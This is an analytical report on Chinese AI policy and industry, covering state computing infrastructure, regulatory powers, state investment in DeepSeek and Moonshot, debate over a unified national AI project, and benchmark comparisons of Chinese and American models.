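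The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a separate body, despite the similar name. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist and former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020. It had support from Beijing's Party committee and government, the science and education ministries, and Peking and Tsinghua universities. BIGAI's researchers doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and want AI to learn by acting in an environment. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020, takes a more mainstream approach and publishes the InternLM family of open-weight language models.

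The five-year plan gives national laboratories the leading role in major state research projects. It also has a full chapter on giving companies more say. They are to take part in national research decisions, and those that lead state projects are to have more freedom to choose their technical approach, their partners and how they spend the money. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, explains the reason in the DigiChina forum. State universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and Chinese companies often fail to use those breakthroughs. The previous plan had one line about this, and Murphy takes the full chapter as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse.

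Officials and journalists also speak of a "national team" of companies. In 2017 the science ministry chose four of them to build shared AI platforms, each in a different field: Baidu in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. The ministry set general rules for the scheme in 2019. According to *The Development of AI Architecture in China* (Agarwal, 2026), leading companies were to open their tools to smaller ones to lower the cost of entry. National team status brought prestige and official favour, but it didn't make a company a state body or stop others from working in the same field.

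The newest member of the national team, China National Data Group, is state-owned. Ding Xuexiang unveiled its plaque on 20 October 2026. The group calls itself a "national team for data services", and its job is to develop data resources and supply them to the AI industry, among others. According to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026), its founders are the State Council, the local authority of the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing, three state telecoms companies and two state electricity grids. The chairman used to run China Unicom, and the general manager was deputy head of the National Data Administration. None of the companies that make China's leading models is among the founders. For now, the state seems to be building up the supply of data and computing for model developers without merging the developers themselves.

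### The national computing network

Training and running AI models takes a lot of electricity, land and cooling. These are expensive in eastern China, where the richest cities are, while the west has space and plenty of wind, solar and hydroelectric power. In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to move some data processing west. It named eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres, with western hubs in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Ningxia and Gansu. Agarwal puts the investment at more than 43.5 billion yuan.

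Services that must respond immediately need computers close to their users, because data takes time to travel. Langfang, about an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres that serve companies such as Huawei and JD.com and the capital's real-time needs, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Training a model or storing old data can tolerate a delay, so that work can move farther away.

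The hubs are part of the national integrated computing network. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics. By June China had 2,185 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second) of computing capacity for AI, 177 per cent more than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). That implies about 790 exaflops in June 2025. More than 70 high-capacity links connected the main hubs and regions, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes for linking computing centres. The capacity total covers machines with many different owners, so it is a poor guide to how much any single developer can use.

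The long-term aim is central scheduling. A user would submit a job without choosing a data centre, and the system would send it to free machines, much as a power grid delivers electricity from whichever plants are running. Official descriptions differ on how close China is to achieving this. Xinhua wrote in October 2026 that the national platform "has now achieved integrated nationwide computing power monitoring and coordination", and that it offered more than 2,000 computing products and connected to over 300 large models.

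Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, was more cautious when he set out the official timetable in July. The first stage is to pool China's computing resources in a single database with live updates, and he said about 70 per cent of them were already in it. In the second stage, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs among selected participants, within one company or between companies that agree to cooperate. The last stage, in which jobs move freely between providers, could take one or two decades, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

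Gao's account is more useful because it distinguishes between knowing where the machines are and being able to use them. Listing someone's chips in a database doesn't give the state, or a rival company, the right to run anything on them. The platform Xinhua describes sounds like a catalogue from which developers can rent capacity, which is worth having but isn't a national pool.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the push for scheduling is mainly a response to American limits on chip exports. She argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but it can reduce waste. The waste is considerable, partly because local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking electricity supply or demand for the capacity. Many state companies and agencies also keep their own small computer rooms.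 About 28 per cent of computing in China runs on cloud services, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States.

The state also helps companies pay for computing power. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have proposed "compute vouchers", typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, which a company can exchange for time in a data centre. These sums could keep a start-up going for a while but would hardly matter to a company the size of Alibaba. The manufacturing opinions call on other local governments to offer compute vouchers too, along with "model vouchers".

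### What the state can compel

Chinese plans mix orders with hopes, often in the same paragraph. As of late 2026, the main instruments compare roughly as follows:

| Instrument | What the state can compel | What it can only encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | Provinces and ministries must fit their plans to it and report on progress | Industrial growth and private research |
| "AI+" and manufacturing opinions | Ministries and local governments must draw up measures | Private companies' use of AI |
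| CAC rules | Companies must register public AI services and follow content rules | Better models |
| Control of central state companies | Managers must follow state priorities, such as building data centres | Use of those data centres by private developers |
| Funds, vouchers and state purchasing | Recipients must meet the conditions | Decisions to apply or bid |
| National computing network | New public centres must follow central siting plans and technical standards | Sharing of privately owned machines |

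The five-year plan distinguishes between binding and indicative goals. For binding goals, which concern public services, the environment and security, the government assigns responsibility to particular regions and departments. Industrial development, which makes up most of the AI programme, falls under indicative goals, for which the government promises only "a favorable policy, institutional, and legal environment", in EUCLERA's translation.

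The industry minister seemed to contradict this in March 2026 by calling "AI + Manufacturing" a mandatory goal, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. But under the manufacturing opinions, officials are mostly supposed to "encourage", "guide" and "support" companies. The remark makes more sense as a message to officials. Regions and departments have to report to the Party leadership on how they are carrying out the plan, and a poor report can hurt an official's career.

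Pressure on officials doesn't always produce what Beijing wants. The unneeded data centres came from local governments trying to meet targets. In response, the new plan gives Beijing more control over where computing centres go.

Central state companies are easier to direct than private ones because the State Council or the Party appoints their leaders. There are 100 of them, including the new data group. Ren (2026) reported in *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* that in February 2026 the head of the agency that supervises them told them to act as key providers of AI computing. A private company could treat such a speech as advice, but doing so would be risky for the head of a central state company such as China Mobile.

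The CAC has the clearest legal power over private developers. In March 2022 it began requiring companies to register their recommendation algorithms, and it later adapted that system for generative AI. Its rules can delay or block a public launch, but they don't cover models a company keeps for its own research.

Companies also have some influence over the rules. The CAC's first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, required all training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars publicly proposed changes, and Baidu lobbied in private. The final version of July 2023 adopted many of the scholars' suggestions, according to Singer and Sheehan. They also describe a harsher period just before this, when regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and state bodies took board seats at some technology companies.

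The Chinese state steers AI companies partly through financial incentives, which are stronger than suggestions but weaker than orders. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 per cent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, so that officials would treat a bid of 100 yuan as if it were 80. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity bills cut by up to half. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, writes in the DigiChina forum that Zhipu adapted its GLM models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Nobody ordered Zhipu to do this, but it would have lost the contracts if it had refused. Sun concludes that the state arranges prices so that its preferred choice is also the cheapest, rather than telling companies which models to build. This applies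 most to companies that sell to the government, and less to developers that earn their money from foreign programmers.

### From a national plan to a laboratory in Wuhan

Wuhan, an industrial and university city about 700 miles from Beijing, is a good example of how these pieces work together. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, CSET researchers Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) follow the city's AI projects through Chinese announcements and news reports.

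The 2017 plan listed general AI models and theory among its research subjects but didn't specify where the work should happen. In May 2021 a national research institute (CASIA), a private company (Huawei) and a local authority (Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone) announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" that would bring AI into the city's factories, businesses and laboratories.

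An AI computing centre opened in the zone that same month, with a capacity of 100 petaflops. In December, Wuhan AI Research, an institute led by CASIA, opened with plans for 200 researchers. It works with CASIA and Huawei to develop Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images. The developers say the third version has 100 billion parameters. By September 2024 the computing centre had grown to 400 petaflops and was reportedly serving 300 companies.

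A second group arrived in November 2022, when Peking University opened an institute in the same zone with Zhu Songchun of BIGAI as chief scientist. The institute works on the embodied AI project. Embodied AI learns by acting in a real or simulated environment, whereas a language model learns mostly from stored text. The institute's main product is a "large-scale social simulator", a three-dimensional virtual society inhabited by AI agents. Officials could test a decision there and watch its long-term effects before imposing it on real people. Zhu has also said the simulator could be used to monitor crowd movements. The first version was running by October 2024, and in March 2025 a BIGAI laboratory head said the virtual society contained millions of people.

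Hannas and colleagues think the simulator matters beyond city management. Its builders expect AI to become more general as it learns from a whole city's activity, and they hope to extend the system to the rest of China. That is possible, but the evidence so far is largely statements by the builders themselves, and a simulator can help a city government without bringing AGI any closer.

The central government's role is less clear. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included realistic simulations with many agents in its guide for AGI research. Hannas and colleagues take this as confirmation of state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote describes a type of research and doesn't mention Wuhan. It shows that national funding was available for such work, but not that Beijing ordered this project. Zhu's institute in Wuhan had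 already been open for almost three years when Beijing told officials, in the "AI+" opinions of August 2025, to "carry out AI social experiments in depth".

Local spending is easier to see in neighbouring Anhui, which wrote its own three-year plan for general AI, for 2023 to 2025, and helped run a national competition in Wuhu that drew more than 300 teams. Winners could get financing and promotion, and some who set up in Anhui could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars, according to Johnson. Inner Mongolia had held its own contest a few days earlier, with more than 120 companies. Provinces compete for the same teams, so some of the money goes on attracting projects that would have gone ahead elsewhere.

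## One national project or managed competition between firms

Some analysts think Beijing is drawing the leading AI laboratories into one effort. Others think it has set up a contest between companies and mostly lets them compete. Provinces bid against each other for AI teams, which suggests that there is no single national project. But central direction can coexist with considerable local waste, and in 2026 state investors put almost 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money before.

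### The case that Beijing is concentrating its effort

Johnson, who thinks AGI has become a central goal of the Party, says China is pursuing it through a "new national system", the Party's term for mobilising state institutions, elite laboratories and companies together. In his account, the state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and sets the standards for evaluating models. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. He calls the result "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power".

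Johnson wrote this in autumn 2025, mostly from policy documents, and his evidence about companies is thin. He mentions that the investment firm Shanda hired Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, to build an AGI venture that would compete with DeepSeek. He takes this as a sign that private capital is moving to match the Party's priorities. He may be right, but after R1's success, investors who didn't care about the Party would also have wanted a rival to DeepSeek.

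He also predicted that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, issued a few months later, set a target for agents but none for model capability.

The investments of 2026 are better evidence than anything Johnson could cite at the time. In June DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, which Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, puts at around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). A state fund for AI took part and was exempt from the terms set for every other investor. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American publication The Information, says the others had to put their money into an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up their voting rights, and promise not to sell for five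 years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. Tencent, the internet group, invested 10 billion yuan on those terms, ten times as much as the state fund.

DeepSeek's second funding round was twice as large as its June round and drew far more state money. The company began raising it in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan and finished in October with about 105.5 billion, or nearly $16 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" among the investors. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the financial firms CICC and Citic Securities each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money (more than 28 billion yuan), compared with 2 per cent (about 1 billion yuan) in June.

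Moonshot gained state-backed shareholders that same summer. On 9 July, 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported a change in the company register that added several funds, including one set up with money from China's national social security fund. Another new shareholder, a Shenzhen partnership called Hexie Growth III, holds 11.76 per cent of Moonshot. According to 华夏时报's *全明星股东阵营！* (2026), the social security fund's governing council supplied 29 per cent of that partnership's money and a Shenzhen city fund supplied 22 per cent. Together, the two state bodies therefore have an indirect interest of about 6 per cent in Moonshot.

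State money is hard for any young Chinese technology company to avoid. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to private equity in China in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. These figures cover only commitments tracked by the data provider Zerone. Investment from Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth has fallen. Officials may be able to influence a laboratory without holding a majority of its shares if its next funding round depends on investors who answer to them.

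Reports in July 2026 also described talks in China about curbing overseas access to Chinese models and foreign funding for the companies that make them. Limits on foreign funding would leave developers more dependent on domestic capital, much of which comes from the state. Limits on access would keep their best work in China. On this view, continued competition between DeepSeek and Moonshot isn't very reassuring, because Beijing could let them compete for now while it acquires the means to combine them later.

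### Which state fund invested in DeepSeek, and what its votes can decide

Jiang reported that the largest backer of DeepSeek's June round was Liang, who put in around 20 billion yuan of his own money. Before the round closed, many people had expected it to be led by the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the "Big Fund" that finances the chip industry. The state investor was instead the National AI Industry Investment Fund. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), an account of the company filing in July, lists that fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28 per cent.

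Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in The Wire China that the AI fund started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the Big Fund. It has a broader purpose than the Big Fund and invests in areas ranging from chip design to AI applications.

The AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan in the second round. DeepSeek updated its registration on 17 November, and 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the shareholders:

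| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Main source of the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan partnership | 17.27% | Investors in the second round |
| Hangzhou Chengli partnership | 7.04% | Investors in the first round |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state |

The entry for the Ningbo partnership is an inference. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's direct and indirect interest at about 67.42 per cent. His registered shares account for less than 26 percentage points of that, so most of the rest must come through the Ningbo partnership.

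Liang also controls the two Hangzhou partnerships, although outside investors supplied their money. In a limited partnership, the limited partners contribute capital but the general partner makes the decisions. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports that both have the same general partner, a company 99 per cent owned by Liang. Through the partnerships and his personal shares, he controls 49.9 per cent of DeepSeek, before counting the largest shareholder's stake.

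The state fund can't outvote him on anything. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the biggest decisions, such as changing a company's articles, merging it or dissolving it. With 0.39 per cent, the fund can neither pass nor block such a decision. A direct shareholder can, however, attend shareholder meetings and ask to inspect the accounts. These rights are of some use at DeepSeek, because *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that investors in the second round received little information about the company. The fund's special treatment seems to have given it better access to information about the business, but not much power over it.

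A private agreement could still give the fund rights out of proportion to its shares, such as a board seat or a veto, and the company register wouldn't show it. Neither 刘 nor 智东西 reports such an agreement at DeepSeek, but it would normally be kept secret.

State-owned companies bought a larger interest in DeepSeek than the AI fund did, but on worse terms. China Mobile supplied 7.65 per cent of the second-round partnership's capital, which works out at about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. That is more than three times the AI fund's share, but Liang's company controls the votes attached to it. The investors on the list that are state-owned or tied to state companies hold about 26 per cent of the partnership, close to the 27 per cent that The Information reported for the whole round. Together with the AI fund, they have an interest of about 5 per cent in DeepSeek. A headline about a 27 per cent state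 share is accurate for the money in one round, but readers could easily think it means the state owns a quarter of the company.

The negotiations also suggest that Beijing wasn't using the round to take charge of DeepSeek. According to 杨, one state investor stayed out because its own rules didn't allow it to invest through DeepSeek's holding structure. Other investors asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned that almost nothing was negotiable. DeepSeek also vetted the list of proposed investors and rejected one that several fund managers wanted to bring in.

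The AI fund has not concentrated its own money either. Its two investments in DeepSeek come to about 3 per cent of its 60 billion yuan. According to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an industry ministry official said on 19 October that the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but didn't name them or give any sums. The same article compares three national-level funds that invest in AI and finds that their portfolios differ greatly. Diversifying is sensible for a fund but fits poorly with an effort to build one national champion.

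### The case for managed competition

Several writers accept that the state is involved throughout Chinese AI but reject the idea that the industry is a single national project. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that Washington has mistaken the state's plan for a description of the industry, and that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Chinese commentators call the resulting competition *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning that it is so fierce it exhausts everyone involved.

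Lin's first example is price competition. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99 per cent, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced that a 75 per cent price cut for V4-Pro would be permanent, weeks before it closed its first funding round. The companies also hire each other's researchers, sometimes with offers worth millions. More than 30 provincial governments back their own AI companies, often against the interests of neighbouring provinces and sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Anhui's development plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its AI spending, rather than national security or instructions from the central government.

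The evidence that firms hire away each other's staff is stronger evidence against a single national project than the evidence that they compete on price. Two companies can compete for customers and still cooperate in research, especially if a government wants them to. It is harder to see how a coordinated research programme would benefit from its members hiring away each other's staff.

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, gives the state a larger role. Yu starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". Yu calls the government's part "infrastructural statecraft", which includes providing electricity, data centres, chips and trained people. For example, Huawei and other Chinese chip designers can count on a minimum level of demand because of purchasing rules, tax breaks and informal guidance that steers state-linked data centres away from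 Nvidia. Yu calls the enterprises' part "managed pluralism", in which many companies compete within a system that the state has built and governs.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *China scaling AI like platform company*, compare the Chinese state to Apple or Nvidia, which design systems that other firms build on and set the rules for using them. The government chooses a strategic direction, opens zones for experiments, buys products and coordinates standards, and private companies compete within that framework. For humanoid robots, the authorities brought together more than 120 companies, academic institutions and industry groups to agree on common standards.

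Yang and Zhang think this explains why Beijing tolerates companies that barely make a profit. Many Chinese solar manufacturers are struggling, yet China controls more than 80 per cent of the solar panel supply chain. Low prices hurt individual firms but spread the technology and strengthen the country's suppliers. Yang and Zhang expect AI to follow a similar path, with open-weight models helping to spread new abilities quickly.

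Lin, by contrast, describes a government struggling to impose any coherence on its companies. He sees a price war as evidence of weak control, whereas Yang and Zhang see it as one of the ways the system works. Their own article gives Lin some support, because it mentions that the government has at times stepped in against "excessive competition", so Beijing evidently doesn't want all of the competition it gets.

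Yang and Zhang also acknowledge serious problems, including bad investments, chronic overcapacity and inefficiency. They say the United States may well keep its lead if the main prize is AGI and most of the benefit goes to whoever develops it first. So they see China's system as better suited to producing cheap, widely used AI than to winning a race for the most capable model. Johnson, who thinks the Party treats frontier research and wide adoption as equally necessary, would presumably reject that contrast.

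In The Wire China, Zhang applies the platform idea to the DeepSeek investment, arguing that the state's stake is meant to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of China's AI supply chain. DeepSeek's models have many users in China and abroad, so if they run well on Chinese chips, they create demand for those chips. She points out that Alibaba has reportedly invested in most of China's leading AI developers, including Moonshot, and has paid for some of these stakes partly in credits for its cloud service. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have made similar deals in the United States.

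Zhang's explanation of the motive is plausible, but she overstates the shareholding's influence when she says it can ensure DeepSeek's products serve China's strategic interests. Her example is DeepSeek's work with Huawei to adapt the V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips. But DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, before the state fund owned any of the company. So something else must have persuaded DeepSeek to start that work, perhaps the difficulty of buying Nvidia chips or a wish to sell to customers who prefer Chinese ones.

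She also notes that the Trump administration was reportedly discussing government stakes in OpenAI and other American laboratories. Few people would conclude from such stakes alone that those companies had become a single national project, and the same caution should apply to China.

### Whether the laboratories share chips, staff, code and results

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that the Chinese state pays for infrastructure, regulates companies and owns shares in them, so the disagreement is easier to settle by looking at how the laboratories work and what they share. In a merged project, DeepSeek and Moonshot would train models on shared machines and see each other's unpublished work. Officials would decide what their researchers worked on and could overrule the founders. Competing companies would keep their machines and secrets to themselves, even if they had the same state investors.

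DeepSeek appears to buy its own chips, at high prices. During the four months of its second funding round, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, according to 智东西. That is more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partly because such chips were becoming more expensive and partly to have money in reserve in case the AI boom collapsed. A laboratory that could draw on a national stock of advanced chips would have had less reason to raise the extra money. DeepSeek may still have access to state computing centres full of Chinese chips, but if so, that access was not enough for its needs.

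Less is known about where Moonshot gets its computing power. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026; the valuation is in Singapore dollars) reports that a White House official accused the company of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. The accusation, even if true, doesn't show whether Moonshot got the chips by itself or with help from the state. Moonshot may also have received some of Alibaba's investment as time on Alibaba's cloud. That would be a form of shared computing, but between private companies with competing models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi.

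Researchers move between Chinese laboratories and take knowledge with them. But according to Lin, they move because rivals hire them away. The company that loses a researcher gets nothing in return. In a coordinated project, managers would place researchers where they were most useful, and laboratories would not need to outbid each other for them.

Code and results are more complicated because the companies have published so much. Moonshot built Kimi K2 in 2025 on a design much like the one DeepSeek had described for its V3 model. This sharing saves Chinese laboratories a lot of duplicated work and may achieve some of what a central project would. But DeepSeek gave the same information to everyone, including its American competitors. A private exchange between the two companies would be much better evidence of coordination.

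Reports on the funding rounds describe no such exchange. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since neither company would have much reason to announce one and a company register wouldn't record it. DeepSeek's decision in December 2026 to restrict access to the weights of its most capable models could make this easier to judge. If DeepSeek keeps its best work closed and Moonshot soon releases something very similar, outsiders will have more reason to suspect that the companies are sharing information privately, though theft, poached staff or independent discovery could also explain the similarity.

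The two companies share several private shareholders: Tencent, the social media company Xiaohongshu, the investment firm Gaorong and an investment arm of the food delivery company Meituan. Common owners could in principle encourage rivals to cooperate or pass information between them. But at DeepSeek, these shareholders have no votes of their own and learn little about the company's work, so they seem to have little opportunity to do either.

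### Whether the state chooses the research goals

In an online meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang repeatedly said that he was committed to AGI. A source told Jiang that Liang wanted DeepSeek to work on "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

This matches the part of official policy that Johnson emphasises, but it fits the "AI+" opinions poorly, since they are mainly about wider use of AI. If officials had written DeepSeek's programme, it would probably have contained much more about manufacturing. The founder and some officials share a goal, but that is also weak evidence about who chose it, because the heads of American laboratories share it too.

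DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips is the clearest case of its engineering serving an official priority. The state has sought for years to reduce China's dependence on foreign chips, and adapting a large model to unfamiliar hardware takes engineers away from other work. DeepSeek may have thought the work worthwhile for its own reasons. Its purchases of expensive Nvidia servers suggest that it hasn't committed to using only Chinese chips, as a laboratory following the official line on self-reliance might have to.

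No comparable details of Moonshot's discussions with its investors have become public. Its models had set Chinese records by April 2026, and the new state-backed funds didn't appear in its register until July, which suggests that they bought into a laboratory that had already succeeded with its own research programme. By late July, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had appeared four times on state television's main evening news, according to 华夏时报. Such official attention can change what a company dares to do in future, but it doesn't explain the models Moonshot had already built.

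### Whether the founders keep control

Liang fairly clearly controls DeepSeek. He owns most of the company, controls the partnerships that hold the outside investors' money, and was wealthy enough to be the largest investor in its first funding round. The second round brought in 31 new partners without changing his control.

Moonshot is much harder to judge. It became a joint-stock company in July 2026, a usual step before a stock market listing, and Yang Zhilin was still its legal representative, according to 界面's *月之暗面变更为股份公司* (2026). A legal representative can sign documents for a company, but holding that role doesn't show how many votes the person has or whether investors can remove them. Hexie Growth III's 11.76 per cent stake is large enough to matter in a close vote. The fund's manager would normally cast those votes, rather than the pension and city funds behind it. Outsiders would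 need to see the shareholders' agreement to know whether Yang could keep his position in a dispute with his investors.

Moonshot seems able to choose among investors, which would reduce its need to accept a demanding shareholder, whether state or private. It sought between $1 billion and $2 billion and raised $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion. By the end of July it was already discussing another round at $50 billion.

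A defender of the concentration view could reply that shareholder votes are the wrong measure of Beijing's control. Lin himself accepts that Beijing has the legal means to make companies do what it wants. Regulators punished Alibaba during the earlier crackdown without owning it. Even a founder with two-thirds of the shares would probably obey a direct order from the Party leadership.

That reply is right about what would happen in a confrontation, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a list of shareholders. But it doesn't establish Johnson's claim that the state is already directing the work. If the power to compel were enough to make companies part of one project, every large company in China would have belonged to it for decades, and the investments of 2026 would add nothing. The available evidence on DeepSeek's chips, goals and ownership suggests that the company makes its own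 decisions while taking account of what officials want. The evidence on Moonshot points in the same direction but is much thinner.

### What is known about a merged project

State shareholdings, state computing centres and official plans that mention AGI are well documented. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) also describes talent, capital and technical resources gathering in Beijing, where Moonshot and Z.ai are based and DeepSeek is expanding. This concentration makes it easier for ministries to influence firms informally, but also for rivals to hire each other's staff, as happens among American laboratories in San Francisco.

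There is no public evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot have trained a model together, that they share research management, or that either has transferred its chips to a central body. A merger like the one imagined in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, would involve all three. A secret programme could exist, or Beijing could start one later, but a merger of whole companies would be difficult to hide because thousands of employees, suppliers and investors would notice it.

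The reported talks in July about limiting overseas access had not stopped Moonshot from making its models available abroad by early December. It released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. At the end of July it was still planning to list in Hong Kong, where foreign investors can buy shares. Strict limits on overseas access or foreign investment would be a significant change, because they would take away choices the company has been making for itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek would still be separate companies with their own researchers and computers.

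Better evidence may come from stock market prospectuses. DeepSeek reportedly plans to file one by the end of 2026 for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to 刘. A prospectus normally discloses who controls a company, what special rights its shareholders have and what major business it does with them. DeepSeek's could show whether the state fund has a veto, and whether China Mobile or another state investor supplies the company with computing power. Moonshot's Hong Kong prospectus should similarly show what control Yang Zhilin has.

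## The case that the lag is longer than six months

DeepSeek, Moonshot and their rivals still work separately, so for now China's lag is the lag of whichever company has the best model. People who think it exceeds six months mostly accept the scores that Chinese developers publish. Their complaint is that the scores come from the wrong tests, and that the comparison leaves out the best American models. The argument has four premises:

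1. Public leaderboards and developers' own announcements make Chinese models look closer to the American frontier than they are.
2. Tests that the developers did not choose show a lag of more than six months.
3. The strongest American models are not public.
4. American computing power is growing faster than China's.

The argument depends on both premises about tests. If independent tests gave eight months but leaderboards were equally trustworthy, there would be no reason to prefer the longer figure. The argument doesn't depend on the unreleased models, which only add months to whatever lag the tests show. Computing power has no bearing on how long the lag is today, but a forecast that the lag will grow depends on limited computing power or some other obstacle to Chinese progress.

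### How leaderboards can flatter a model

Bloomberg Intelligence's score gap fell to 6 per cent in June 2026. TNW attributed much of the fall to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps using tools. A month later, CAISI rated the same model level with an American model that was six months old. The two results are compatible because CAISI's scale combines many skills, not just agentic coding.

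Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July raised the same problem. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with the model. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those American models had been out for seven weeks, so at face value there was almost no lag. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work. None tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, none involved very long texts, and there was little serious mathematics.

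The essay then calculates Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. The lag is 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (a different index from the one behind Raschka's 64 days), which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agentic tasks and short programming problems. It is 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The lower figure in each range counts from the first American model above Kimi K3, and the higher one from the last American model below it.

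The choice of index roughly triples the lag of a single model, which is good support for the premise about leaderboards, but it doesn't get the lag past six months. Only the essay's trend-line estimate does, at 6.1 months, and that estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. Epoch's September table has the model at 157.3, which lowers the trend-line lag to about five months.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

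The case for a lag well above six months leans most heavily on the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI published on 1 May 2026, a week after the model came out. CAISI had committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests after seeing the results, although it could still have started with tests that suited American models. The published scores cover nine benchmarks in five domains:

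| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
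| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking exercises. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. In each PortBench task, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and "semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

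DeepSeek's own technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's combined scale Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, which gives Opus roughly three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored 749, not far below China's flagship. (V4 Pro was usually the cheaper of the two to run. CAISI compared their costs on seven benchmarks, and V4 Pro cost less on five.)

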